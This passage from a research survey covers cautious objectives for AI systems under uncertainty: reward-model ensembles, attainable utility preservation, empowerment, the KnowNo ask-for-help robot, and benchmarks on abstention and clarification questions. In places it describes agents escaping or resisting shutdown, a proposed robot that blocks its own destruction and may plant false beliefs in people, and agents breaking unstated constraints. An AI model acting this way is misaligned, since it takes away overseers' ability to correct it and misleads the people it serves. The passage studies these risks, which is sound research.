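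The reference point matters here too, because each reward model's zero is arbitrary. The models usually learn from people's comparisons of answers to the same question, which show only how much better one answer is than another. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies worst-case planning to a method that trains language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward is implied by how much more probable training has made an answer. Before taking the lowest reward in the ensemble, the paper's version subtracts each member's average reward over answers to the same question in the data, which gives all the members a common zero.

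Caution can also come in after training. A simple way to get better answers from a language model is to generate many and keep the one with the highest score. But the more answers there are, the more likely it is that the winner owes its score to an error in the reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) therefore subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

cautious score = score − λ × uncertainty

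If λ is 1, a familiar answer with a score of 7 and an uncertainty of 0.5 ends up at 6.5. It ranks above an unfamiliar one with a score of 9 and an uncertainty of 3, which ends up at 6.

These methods depend on measuring uncertainty well, and an ensemble can detect an unfamiliar answer only if its members disagree about it. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may all learn to favour confident answers full of citations. If nobody checked the citations, every member may give a high score to an answer with invented ones, so even the lowest score will be high.

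## Keeping options open as a default objective

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes that a robot should pursue the reward its designers wrote while keeping changes in its ability to pursue other rewards as small as possible. Unlike worst-case planning, this precaution can work even when the robot never considers the true reward function. The paper gives the example of a factory robot with a badly written reward function. If the robot goes to the wrong place, its designers can correct the reward and little is lost, but if it breaks an expensive machine, the correction comes too late.

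### Attainable utility preservation

The method is called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside the one for the task. For each auxiliary reward and each action, the robot learns a value Q, the total reward it could expect if it took that action now and then did its best to maximise that auxiliary reward. It compares each Q with the Q for doing nothing:

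penalty = sum over auxiliary rewards of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ sum over auxiliary rewards of Q(doing nothing)

The division turns the penalty into a share of what the robot could achieve anyway, so the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter. λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose a crate stands on the robot's shortest route, and pushing it would wedge it in a corner for good. With three auxiliary rewards and a λ of 0.67, the sums might look like this:

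| Action | Q for the three auxiliary rewards | Penalty | Task reward | AUP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10, 8, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the crate into the corner | 4, 8, 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Go round the crate | 9.5, 8, 6.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.87 |

The robot goes round. If λ were below 0.3, it would push the crate.

Turner and colleagues made the penalty count gains as well as losses because escaping shutdown raises every Q-value compared with doing nothing. If only losses counted, the robot could hide from its operators without any penalty. Counting gains still seems odd in one respect, since nobody minds a robot becoming more capable of doing the right thing.

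Looking one step ahead isn't always enough. In one example, an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the robot stays on, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.996. Disabling the switch now gives a Q of 250. Doing nothing gives 249, because the robot could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the difference between staying on and being off is about 250. To capture that difference, the robot uses a model of the world to simulate several steps of inactivity after each choice, then compares the Q values at the end.

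### What counts as doing nothing

Turner and colleagues considered three baselines. The robot can compare the world with its starting state, with the world as it would now be if the robot had never acted, or with what would happen if the robot did nothing from now on. They call the last baseline stepwise inaction, and the formulas above use it.

The experiments tested the baselines in five small grid worlds, each designed to elicit one fault from the robot. Each auxiliary reward assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. The table shows which versions got the best available outcome.

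| Version | Leaves the crate movable | Avoids hitting a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Doesn't undo its own rescue of a vase | Lets a pallet reach a worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starting state as baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Never having acted as baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
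| Counting only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No simulation of later steps | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The robot that used the starting state as its baseline blocked the pallet because it treated the pallet's ordinary movement as a change to prevent. The robot that compared the world with one in which it had never acted earned its reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt, then put the vase back so that it would break. An earlier method, relative reachability, penalises a robot for making states of the world harder to reach. It failed the vase and off-switch tests. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to its baseline and to its counting only losses, and expect it to pass all five tests if it used their choices for both.

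These are pass-or-fail results from tiny worlds that the researchers designed around known faults. They show that a penalty for changing the world can itself cause damage if the designer picks the wrong baseline, but they don't measure how often a full-sized robot would meet such cases.

### Why random rewards can protect the real one

Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to avoid the side effects, even though none of them described those side effects and the correct reward function didn't have to be among them. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent's abilities to pursue different rewards are correlated. If they were unrelated, a designer would expect to need an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to resemble "don't wedge the crate". Breaking a machine, for example, makes it harder to pursue every goal that involves the machine, and probably the unknown correct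 goal too.

A later proof covers reversible actions. Suppose the robot can certainly get from one state to another in at most k steps, and back again in at most k steps. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the best total reward available from the two states then differs by no more than:

(1 − γ^k) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount per step. If γ is 0.996 and k is 2, the limit is just under 2, out of a possible 250. The limit also applies to the true reward, whatever it is, so a quickly reversible move does little lasting harm to any such goal. The limit doesn't guarantee that a random set of rewards will register every irreversible harm, which is an empirical question.

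The penalty is also the same for finishing the job as for a harmful loss of options. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary Q-value to 0, so the robot received a reward of 1 − λ for success and never finished when λ was above 1.

### From grid worlds to SafeLife

SafeLife is a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid and earns points for building or removing patterns. Any disturbance to the green patterns counts as a side effect, which the agent's reward function doesn't include. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) wrote that attainable utility preservation (AUP) needed more research before anyone could use it in large, changing environments like SafeLife.

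Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) addressed this problem in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, using SafeLife, which has billions of possible states, too many to give each a random reward. They let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress each view of the grid into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They then compared the agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

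| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The higher rewards were surprising because Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance somewhat. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to make the task easier to learn. They also tried a cruder rule, which penalised every cell that differed from its starting state. An agent trained with this rule caused fewer side effects than AUP when removing red cells and when building among more green cells, but earned less reward in both tasks. In the last task, where the world changes by itself, it usually earned no reward.

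The evidence is promising but uneven. The researchers tested the agents mainly in the environments where they had trained, and they could not explain why one auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight. They also note that an agent may have distant effects that its own auxiliary values don't reflect. For example, a robot that leaks a confidential document may still be able to do everything it could do before.

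Someone also has to choose λ. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious when λ reached 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the original method offers no principled way to set λ for a desired level of safety and no guarantee about how often violations occur. It proposes adjusting λ as the system runs, using statistical methods that bound the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That bound can cover only outcomes someone has classed as undesirable, so the problem of unlisted harms returns when those outcomes are defined.

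### Increasing the person's influence

AUP restrains a system that already has a task, and it protects the system's own abilities rather than the person's. Nayebi's corrigible agent uses a penalty of this kind for one of its five objectives. An assistant whose only job is to help needs a more active objective to follow when it doesn't know the person's goal.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) suggested that an assistive system should increase the person's empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Their example is a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. Opening B and C lets her choose among three outcomes, including staying where she is, so her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Opening A and D as well would not increase it.

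When actions have uncertain results, simple counting isn't enough. The general definition uses mutual information, the amount that knowing someone's actions tells an observer about the state that follows:

empowerment = highest value, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; final state)

If two doors lead to the same room, knowing which one a person chose tells the observer nothing about where she is, and the mutual information is 0. If they lead to different rooms and she picks each half the time, it is 1 bit. Du and colleagues add this quantity to the assistant's reward:

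assistant's reward = general reward + c × person's empowerment

The general reward covers matters such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on empowerment.

### Comparison with assistants that infer goals

In the first experiment, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference, using 100 randomly placed goals for each starting position. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in those trials.

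| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had put a block on top of the real goal. The person then stood next to it and waited, which gave the assistant no more evidence, so it never moved the block. The third row shows that this can happen even with a complete list, because an assistant can still block the right square when it is unsure which one matters. The empowering assistant never got stuck, but it took longer because it cleared paths to everywhere. Goal inference was clearly better when the list was short and correct.

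Empowerment is slow to compute, so for a test with people Du and colleagues used a rough substitute, the spread of final positions after ten random sequences of actions. Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a game where the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two software copilots. Both copilots were trained with a reward for landing at the flags but could not see where the flags were. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that also received the empowerment bonus (p < 0.0001).

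The second copilot had learned to steady the craft. Players agreed more strongly that it made parts of the game easier, 6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale. They also rated their control of the craft higher, 4.7 against 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing would give up the craft's ability to go anywhere.

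### Empowerment without a model of the goal

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced the highest possible influence with the influence the person actually has, given how she tends to behave. They call this effective empowerment:

effective empowerment = sum over time steps t of γ^t × I(person's action at t; a later state)

The assistant learns to predict later states twice, once knowing the person's action and once without it. Its training reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

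reward = ln[P(later state | situation, both actions) ÷ P(later state | situation, assistant's action)]

The reward is high when the person's action makes a real difference to what follows. Using actual behaviour makes effective empowerment easier to estimate, but the estimate is 0 in any situation where the person always takes the same action, however useful the assistant is.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link with what people want. If the person is noisily rational, every state is reachable and γ is close enough to 1, then:

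√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β ÷ e) × person's average reward

Here e is about 2.72. Empowerment therefore sets a minimum for the average reward. The proof also assumes that the person's reward function is equally likely to be any division of a fixed total among the states of the world. This prior over goals is strange, since people care far more about some states than others. A higher minimum doesn't ensure a higher average, and the average can rise while someone with an unusual goal is worse off.

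They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner that had learned by imitating human play. The scores are rewards in three kitchens:

| Assistant | Asymmetric kitchen | Ring-shaped kitchen | Cramped kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers the reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| Du and colleagues' method | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Acts at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

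Effective empowerment came first every time in these tests, which involved no real people. But the assistant that inferred rewards was a weak baseline, doing no better than random behaviour in the ring-shaped kitchen and much worse than random in the cramped one. The results show that empowerment can work in a game with many states, but they are little evidence of how it compares with good goal inference.

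### When doing nothing is dangerous

AUP's choice of baseline involves much of the judgement about what a person wants that both approaches are meant to avoid. The baseline is doing nothing, which in a moving car means leaving the wheel and pedals as they are. Suppose the car is heading for a stationary lorry, and its auxiliary values would add up to 20 if it braked and 2 if it didn't, since a wrecked car can do very little. The penalty for braking is the difference, 18. Dividing that by the baseline value of 2 and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives about 6, so the car will brake only if its task reward favours braking by more than that.

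Counting only losses would remove this penalty, but it would also let a robot evade its off switch. A crash and a shutdown score the same on the robot's auxiliary values, because each leaves it unable to pursue anything. A designer could instead define the baseline as a controlled stop at the roadside. This is sensible, but it requires the designer to know that people want to survive the journey. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some environments have no action that amounts to doing nothing.

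### When people want fewer options

Myers and colleagues think the main risk of maximising empowerment may be that many worthwhile goals close off others. For example, a couple who have a child can take fewer kinds of holiday. An assistant that only counted options would have the same fault as the hovering lunar lander, and might try to talk the couple out of having a child.

A possible reply is that a choice is worth keeping only if the person can eventually make it. Heitzig and Potham build this into their measure of human power, which they proposed in 2025 and developed further the following year. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they gave a "cautious assessment" that such an objective might be safer than one based directly on utility. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they define a person's power by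 how well she could attain each of many possible goals:

power = log₂ of the sum over possible goals of (probability of attaining the goal)²

They discount the probability for delay and suggest an exponent of 2, which favours reliable choices over gambles. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of four goals has a power of 2 bits. If a robot never let her make an irreversible choice, the goals that need one would drop out of the sum. The robot would therefore ask her to confirm such an order and then obey it. In their example, where a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and a one-step delay carries a 1% penalty, one confirmation is best.

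The measure also accounts for human error. A noisily rational person picks the wrong item more often from a long menu, so adding items eventually reduces her power. The best length is about e^β − 1, which is 6 items if β is 2 and 19 if β is 3. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would keep adding items.

However, the robot still has to count possible goals, and the count depends on how its model describes the world. If the model distinguishes 16 colours of mug but only two outcomes of an illness, a free choice of mug is worth 4 bits and control over the illness is worth 1. Giving every goal equal weight is itself a judgment about what matters. Heitzig and Potham list the model's level of detail and the choice of possible goals among the things that could go wrong.

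### When helping one person disempowers another

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a second person to the grid. The assistant helps a user while a bystander pursues her own goals among the same boxes and walls. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, trained each assistant with two objectives, and measured whether the bystander ended up with less empowerment than she would have had beside an assistant that acted at random.

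| What the assistant can do | Layouts where a bystander lost empowerment: assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Neither objective gave the assistant any reason to harm or protect the bystander. The difference between the objectives was statistically significant only with the two more capable assistants. In those cases, the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever she moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated her movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to infer. The empowering assistant already assumed that she would move at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

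The rates give the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered, but not how much influence she lost. They also depend on the baseline, as AUP does. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant never freed her because doing so didn't help the user. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is an assistant that acts randomly, which would sometimes have freed her by moving the box. It wouldn't count if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

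As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. The researchers say there is no correct way to weight the two people, and that the assistant would need to know what actions every bystander can take.

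Heitzig and Potham do choose weights, and they favour whoever has least:

group power = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξ × person's power)

A larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. With ξ at 1, two people with 2 bits each have a group power of 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the group power falls to about 0.7, although the total is still 4 bits. If two people start with 1 bit each and one loses it, no increase in the other's power can compensate. Heitzig and Potham defend this as a form of minimal individual rights, and admit that it may seem extreme.

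Heitzig and Potham's robot would have other habits that people might not welcome. It would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently reduce the power of people who rely on its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot would do these things only when doing so increased human power by their measure, so it isn't clear that the behaviour is bad. This assumes their measure is right, which a critic would dispute. They also suggest adding a penalty for misleading people, and making the robot plan for a small chance that it will malfunction, so that people don't become too dependent on it. The work is purely theoretical, and they call for independent attempts to find flaws in it.

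Heitzig and Potham, like Du and colleagues, suggest combining goal inference with objectives that keep people's options open, though neither paper tests this. Du and colleagues note that when their goal-inferring assistant got stuck because a block was on the real goal, it could have freed the person by switching to empowerment. In Heitzig and Potham's version, the robot would start with equal weights on all possible goals and adjust them as it watched what people did. If it learned slowly, it would mostly keep options open. If it learned quickly, it would behave like an ordinary assistant, with the usual risk of becoming certain of the wrong goal.

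## A language-model robot with the choice "an option not listed here"

A robot that can hold a conversation can ask people what they want, which is a more direct default than keeping their options open, but it still has to work out when to ask. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) described KnowNo, which uses a language model to plan a robot's next step and a statistical rule to determine whether the robot acts on the plan or asks a person. The model always has to score the choice "an option not listed here", so KnowNo has an explicit catch-all.

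### From an instruction to a question

In their main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The person means the plastic bowl, and heating the metal one could start a fire. KnowNo goes through four stages:

1. The language model receives a text description of the scene, the instruction, and a few examples of plans from other scenes. It proposes four different next steps.
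2. The system adds "an option not listed here" and shuffles the five choices.
3. It asks the model to name the correct choice with a single letter, and records the probability that the model gives each letter. These probabilities are the scores.
4. It keeps every choice whose score reaches a threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the person the choices it has kept and asks.

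Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias against longer options. A long sentence tends to be less probable than a short one because each extra word multiplies the total by another probability below 1. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences in a simulated task with vague instructions such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help every time, compared with 79% of the time when it used letters.

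For the two bowls, the scores might look like this:

| Choice | Score |
|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.50 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.36 |
| An option not listed here | 0.07 |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.05 |
| Put the metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.02 |

### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

Language models are often overconfident, so a step that a model scores at 0.50 may be right less than half the time. Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold without assuming that the scores are accurate. It needs calibration examples, which here are scenarios of the same kind for which somebody has recorded the right choice. For each example, the system looks up the score the model gave to the right choice.

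Suppose there are nine calibration examples, and the right choices scored 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.64, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.06. The rule for the threshold is:

threshold = the kth highest of these scores, where k = (number of examples + 1) × target, rounded up

For a target of 80%, k is 10 × 0.8, or 8, and the threshold is 0.30. If the new scenario and the nine old ones all come from the same source, the score of the new right choice is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens 20% of the time, so the kept set contains the right choice at least 80% of the time.

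The target decides what happens to the bowls:

| Target | Threshold | Choices kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.45 | Plastic bowl in the microwave | Acts |
| 80% | 0.30 | Either bowl in the microwave | Asks which bowl |
| 90% | 0.06 | Either bowl in the microwave, or an option not listed | Asks which bowl, or whether the person wants something else |

The argument holds even if the scores are inaccurate. If the model often gives the right choice a low score, the threshold falls, so the robot keeps more choices and asks more often. Ren and colleagues cite a proof that if the scores are the true probabilities, the sets of choices the robot keeps are as small as possible on average.

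The 80% is an average over many possible sets of calibration examples, and nine unusually easy examples would set the threshold too high. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and calibrated to a rate slightly above their target, about 89% for a target of 85%, so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. Recording the right choices took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

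In a longer task, each step affects what the robot sees next, so the steps can't count as separate examples. Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one example and give it the score of its lowest-scoring correct step. If that score reaches the threshold, the scores of all the other correct steps do too, so the target applies to the whole task.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same source as the calibration examples, so it doesn't cover a robot that was calibrated in an office kitchen and then used in a hospital. It also requires that the text description mention every relevant object, that the robot be able to carry out the step it chooses, and that the person answer its questions correctly.

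The guarantee also applies to all scenarios together, not to each kind separately, which matters most when every proposed step is wrong. Suppose the person wants the robot to heat a bowl of soup that is in the fridge, and none of the four proposals is right. The right choice is then "an option not listed here". Without this choice, no threshold could put a right answer in the kept set, and if all the proposals were wrong in 20% of scenarios, the system couldn't meet a target above 80%.

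If the scores are the same as before, a robot with a 90% target keeps "an option not listed here", and the person can tell it about the soup. With an 80% target, it asks which of the two bowls to heat. The person sees that neither is right and stops the robot, which counts as a failure but does no damage. With a 70% target, it puts the empty plastic bowl in the microwave. Even a question that offers only wrong choices gives some protection, because the person can object.

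KnowNo's written rule is to act whenever it has kept a single choice. If that choice is "an option not listed here", the robot has no action to carry out, so it would have to ask in this case too.

Now suppose that all the proposals are wrong in 10% of scenarios and the target is 85%. The robot could fail in all of those scenarios and still meet its target, as long as it succeeded in about 94% of the others. If such scenarios are more common than the target allows for, they will show up in the calibration examples and lower the threshold, but this is a crude remedy. Suppose the two lowest calibration scores had both been 0.02, because the model gave "an option not listed here" a low probability when it was the right choice. The 80% threshold would then have been 0.02, and the robot would have kept all five choices for the bowls.

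KnowNo takes its score for "an option not listed here" directly from the language model, so nobody has to specify a prior or a likelihood. Calibration corrects that score on average, but it can't make the model better at detecting when the right option is missing from its list.

### The robot experiments

In simulation, an arm moved coloured blocks and bowls according to instructions that were vague about an object's name, a quantity or a position. KnowNo came closest overall to its 85% target. It asked 18% of the time when only the names were vague, 69% for positions and 79% for quantities.

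The main alternative, Simple Set, uses the same scores but treats them as accurate probabilities. It adds choices, starting with the highest-scoring, until their scores total the target. At some levels of success, KnowNo needed 24% less help than Simple Set. Another method ran the model with 20 different prompts and counted how often it picked each choice. This sometimes did well but took 20 times the computation, and in some scenarios none of the 20 runs picked the right answer. Asking the model whether it was certain also worked well at some levels of success, but gave the user no way to set a target.

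Ren and colleagues then used real robots. One sorted toy food by a person's tastes after learning only some of them, and another did errands in an office kitchen. The researchers adjusted Simple Set to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo in simulation, so that the amount of help the two methods needed could be compared.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
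|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food: KnowNo, target 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food: Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food: never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen: KnowNo, target 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen: Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen: never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than its target because the guarantee covers the choice of plan, and the robot sometimes chose the right plan but failed to carry it out. It also asked for help in two thirds of trials, which would be tiresome in an ordinary kitchen, although Ren and colleagues had deliberately included many ambiguous instructions. When they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which tended to pick the letters D and E, the share of right plans stayed at 87% but requests for help rose to 86%.

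Later papers try to make the robot ask for help less often. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model write an explanation before it scores the choices. The paper shows one scenario where KnowNo asked too often and another where it overstepped, both with a target of 85%. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce small kept sets, and reports fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with.

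The robot comparisons don't show how much "an option not listed here" contributed, because the rival methods either scored the same five choices or used no list. Most of the ambiguity was also about which of a few obvious things the person meant.

### Can language models reject a whole list?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* by giving 28 models exam questions from MMLU, a standard collection covering 57 subjects. When "None of the above" replaced the right answer, scores fell by 30 to 50%. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. When the same words replaced a wrong answer, scores hardly changed, so the phrase itself wasn't confusing the models.

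Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made the same substitution and found that accuracy on the MMLU questions fell by an average of 57%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing. Models trained to reason at length did better, and OpenAI's o3-mini fell only from 89% to 65%.

Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on examples of such questions. This raised its score from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was right, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when another answer was right. A robot trained this way would notice more often that a person's goal was missing from its list, but it would also ask more often when the goal was on the list.

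Newer models are better at rejecting a list that lacks the right answer, but they still make mistakes on questions they can answer. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took mathematics questions with ten options and removed the right one. They told the models to reply "ABSTAIN" if no option was valid, and that they would lose a point for a wrong choice. To separate failing to notice that the answer was missing from not knowing the answer, they looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier run. GPT-5 picked a wrong option for 10.2% of these, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 19.4%.

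The wording of the instruction mattered much more than the size of the penalty. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and 9.1% of the time when the prompt also said that there might be no valid option. Mathematics may be the easiest case, because a model can work out the answer and then see that it isn't listed. GPT-5-mini's error rate was 42.2% on questions from many subjects and 12.8% in mathematics, though the two sets of questions differed in other ways.

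KnowNo lists its catch-all as one of the choices, which probably helps. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on questions about long passages after removing some of the answers. In one format, each model matched five questions to a shared pool of options and could leave a question unmatched. In the other, each question had its own list of options that included "none of these".

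| Model | Answered although the answer was missing: shared pool | Printed "none of these" | Declined although the answer was there: shared pool | Printed "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 12% | 14% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 52% | 0% | 11% |

All eleven models gave fewer false answers with the printed choice, but ten also declined more questions they could have answered. The formats differ in more than the printed choice, so it may not account for the whole change. The models also answered with little or no reasoning beforehand, so they can probably do better than these results suggest.

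It is easier to reject a list when its wrong choices are absurd than when they are close to the truth. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models designed to choose from lists picked "none of the above" 93 to 100% of the time when the other choices were random, but 7 to 37% of the time when they were plausible wrong choices about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Without "none of the above", these legal lists had no correct choice, yet the models chose from them with an average confidence of 0.83 or more, much like a goal recogniser with a closed list.

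KnowNo's lists are probably the difficult kind, because the language model itself proposed the four steps as plausible. But KnowNo's standard is easier to meet than the one in these tests, because "an option not listed here" only has to reach the threshold, not get the highest score.

A model may decline often without noticing that the right answer is missing. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 questions based on Arctic research for *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* and gave eight recent models two versions of each, one with the right answer and one without. Both versions included the choice "I abstain from answering". Removing the right answer increased abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. OpenAI's Astra had the largest increase, 11 points, but it had already abstained on 63% of questions when the right answer was there. The increase was statistically significant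 for only two of the eight models. The questions are very specialised, and a model that doesn't know the answer can hardly notice its absence, so the study is weaker evidence than Kim and Jung's about whether models reject a list.

Questions about what somebody prefers are closer to goal inference. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when the information given didn't settle a person's preferences, models made arbitrary assumptions, for example by completing a ranking in alphabetical order. Offering an explicit "uncertain" choice stopped this in some settings but not others.

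*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that telling the open models it tested how sure they must be before answering did not control how often they abstained. Raising the stated confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made little difference, although changing the format of the abstention reply did change how often they abstained. KnowNo avoids this problem because it applies the threshold outside the model, to scores it has checked against examples.

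### Do language models ask when a request is unclear?

Noticing that the right answer is missing and asking for clarification are separate abilities. The instruction "Place the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous even though the right step is on the list, and a model could be good at noticing missing answers but never ask which of two listed answers a person meant.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on 1,000 questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Most models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous. But when given just the question, the models nearly always answered it. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions, and adding relevant Wikipedia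 passages made the models ask less often.

Su and Cardie conclude that the models recognise ambiguity without showing it. The gap between what they recognise and what they show is large, but they may recognise ambiguity less well than it seems. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that calls nearly every question ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones.

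In KnowNo, a rule outside the model produces the question when the model spreads its scores over both bowls. A language-model agent that works through a task on a computer usually has no such rule and must decide for itself when to ask. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied these agents on 48 tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory. They wrote a complete version of each task and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either vague or missing. They ran five models, each with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work.

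Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked for information in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5 to 10.7% with the other three. The harness affected the rate more than the model did. Nobody answered the requests, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by assuming that an agent that asked would have done as well as it did on the complete version.

| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
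|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, many agents got stuck, and some asked questions. The estimate suggests that answering those questions would have tripled the success rate, though it would still have been less than half the rate for the complete task.

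Missing constraints were more dangerous because they didn't stop the work. The agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but broke rules nobody had told them about, such as a ban on using a certain data source. They had little reason to ask, since they already had a goal and a way to reach it. Similarly, a robot that recognises two plausible bowls will ask which one to heat. If the instruction mentions the plastic bowl, the robot will probably heat it without asking, even if the person was saving the food inside for somebody else.

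## Systems that add new goals while they run

When none of KnowNo's proposed steps is right, the robot depends on a person to say what to do. A system could instead generate more possibilities itself, as people often do. If a friend gets up and walks to the kitchen, you might guess that she wants a snack or a cup of tea, and settle on the snack when she opens the fridge. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models people as making quick guesses about goals, then using Bayes' rule to check them against behaviour.

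### Guessing a word from stacked blocks

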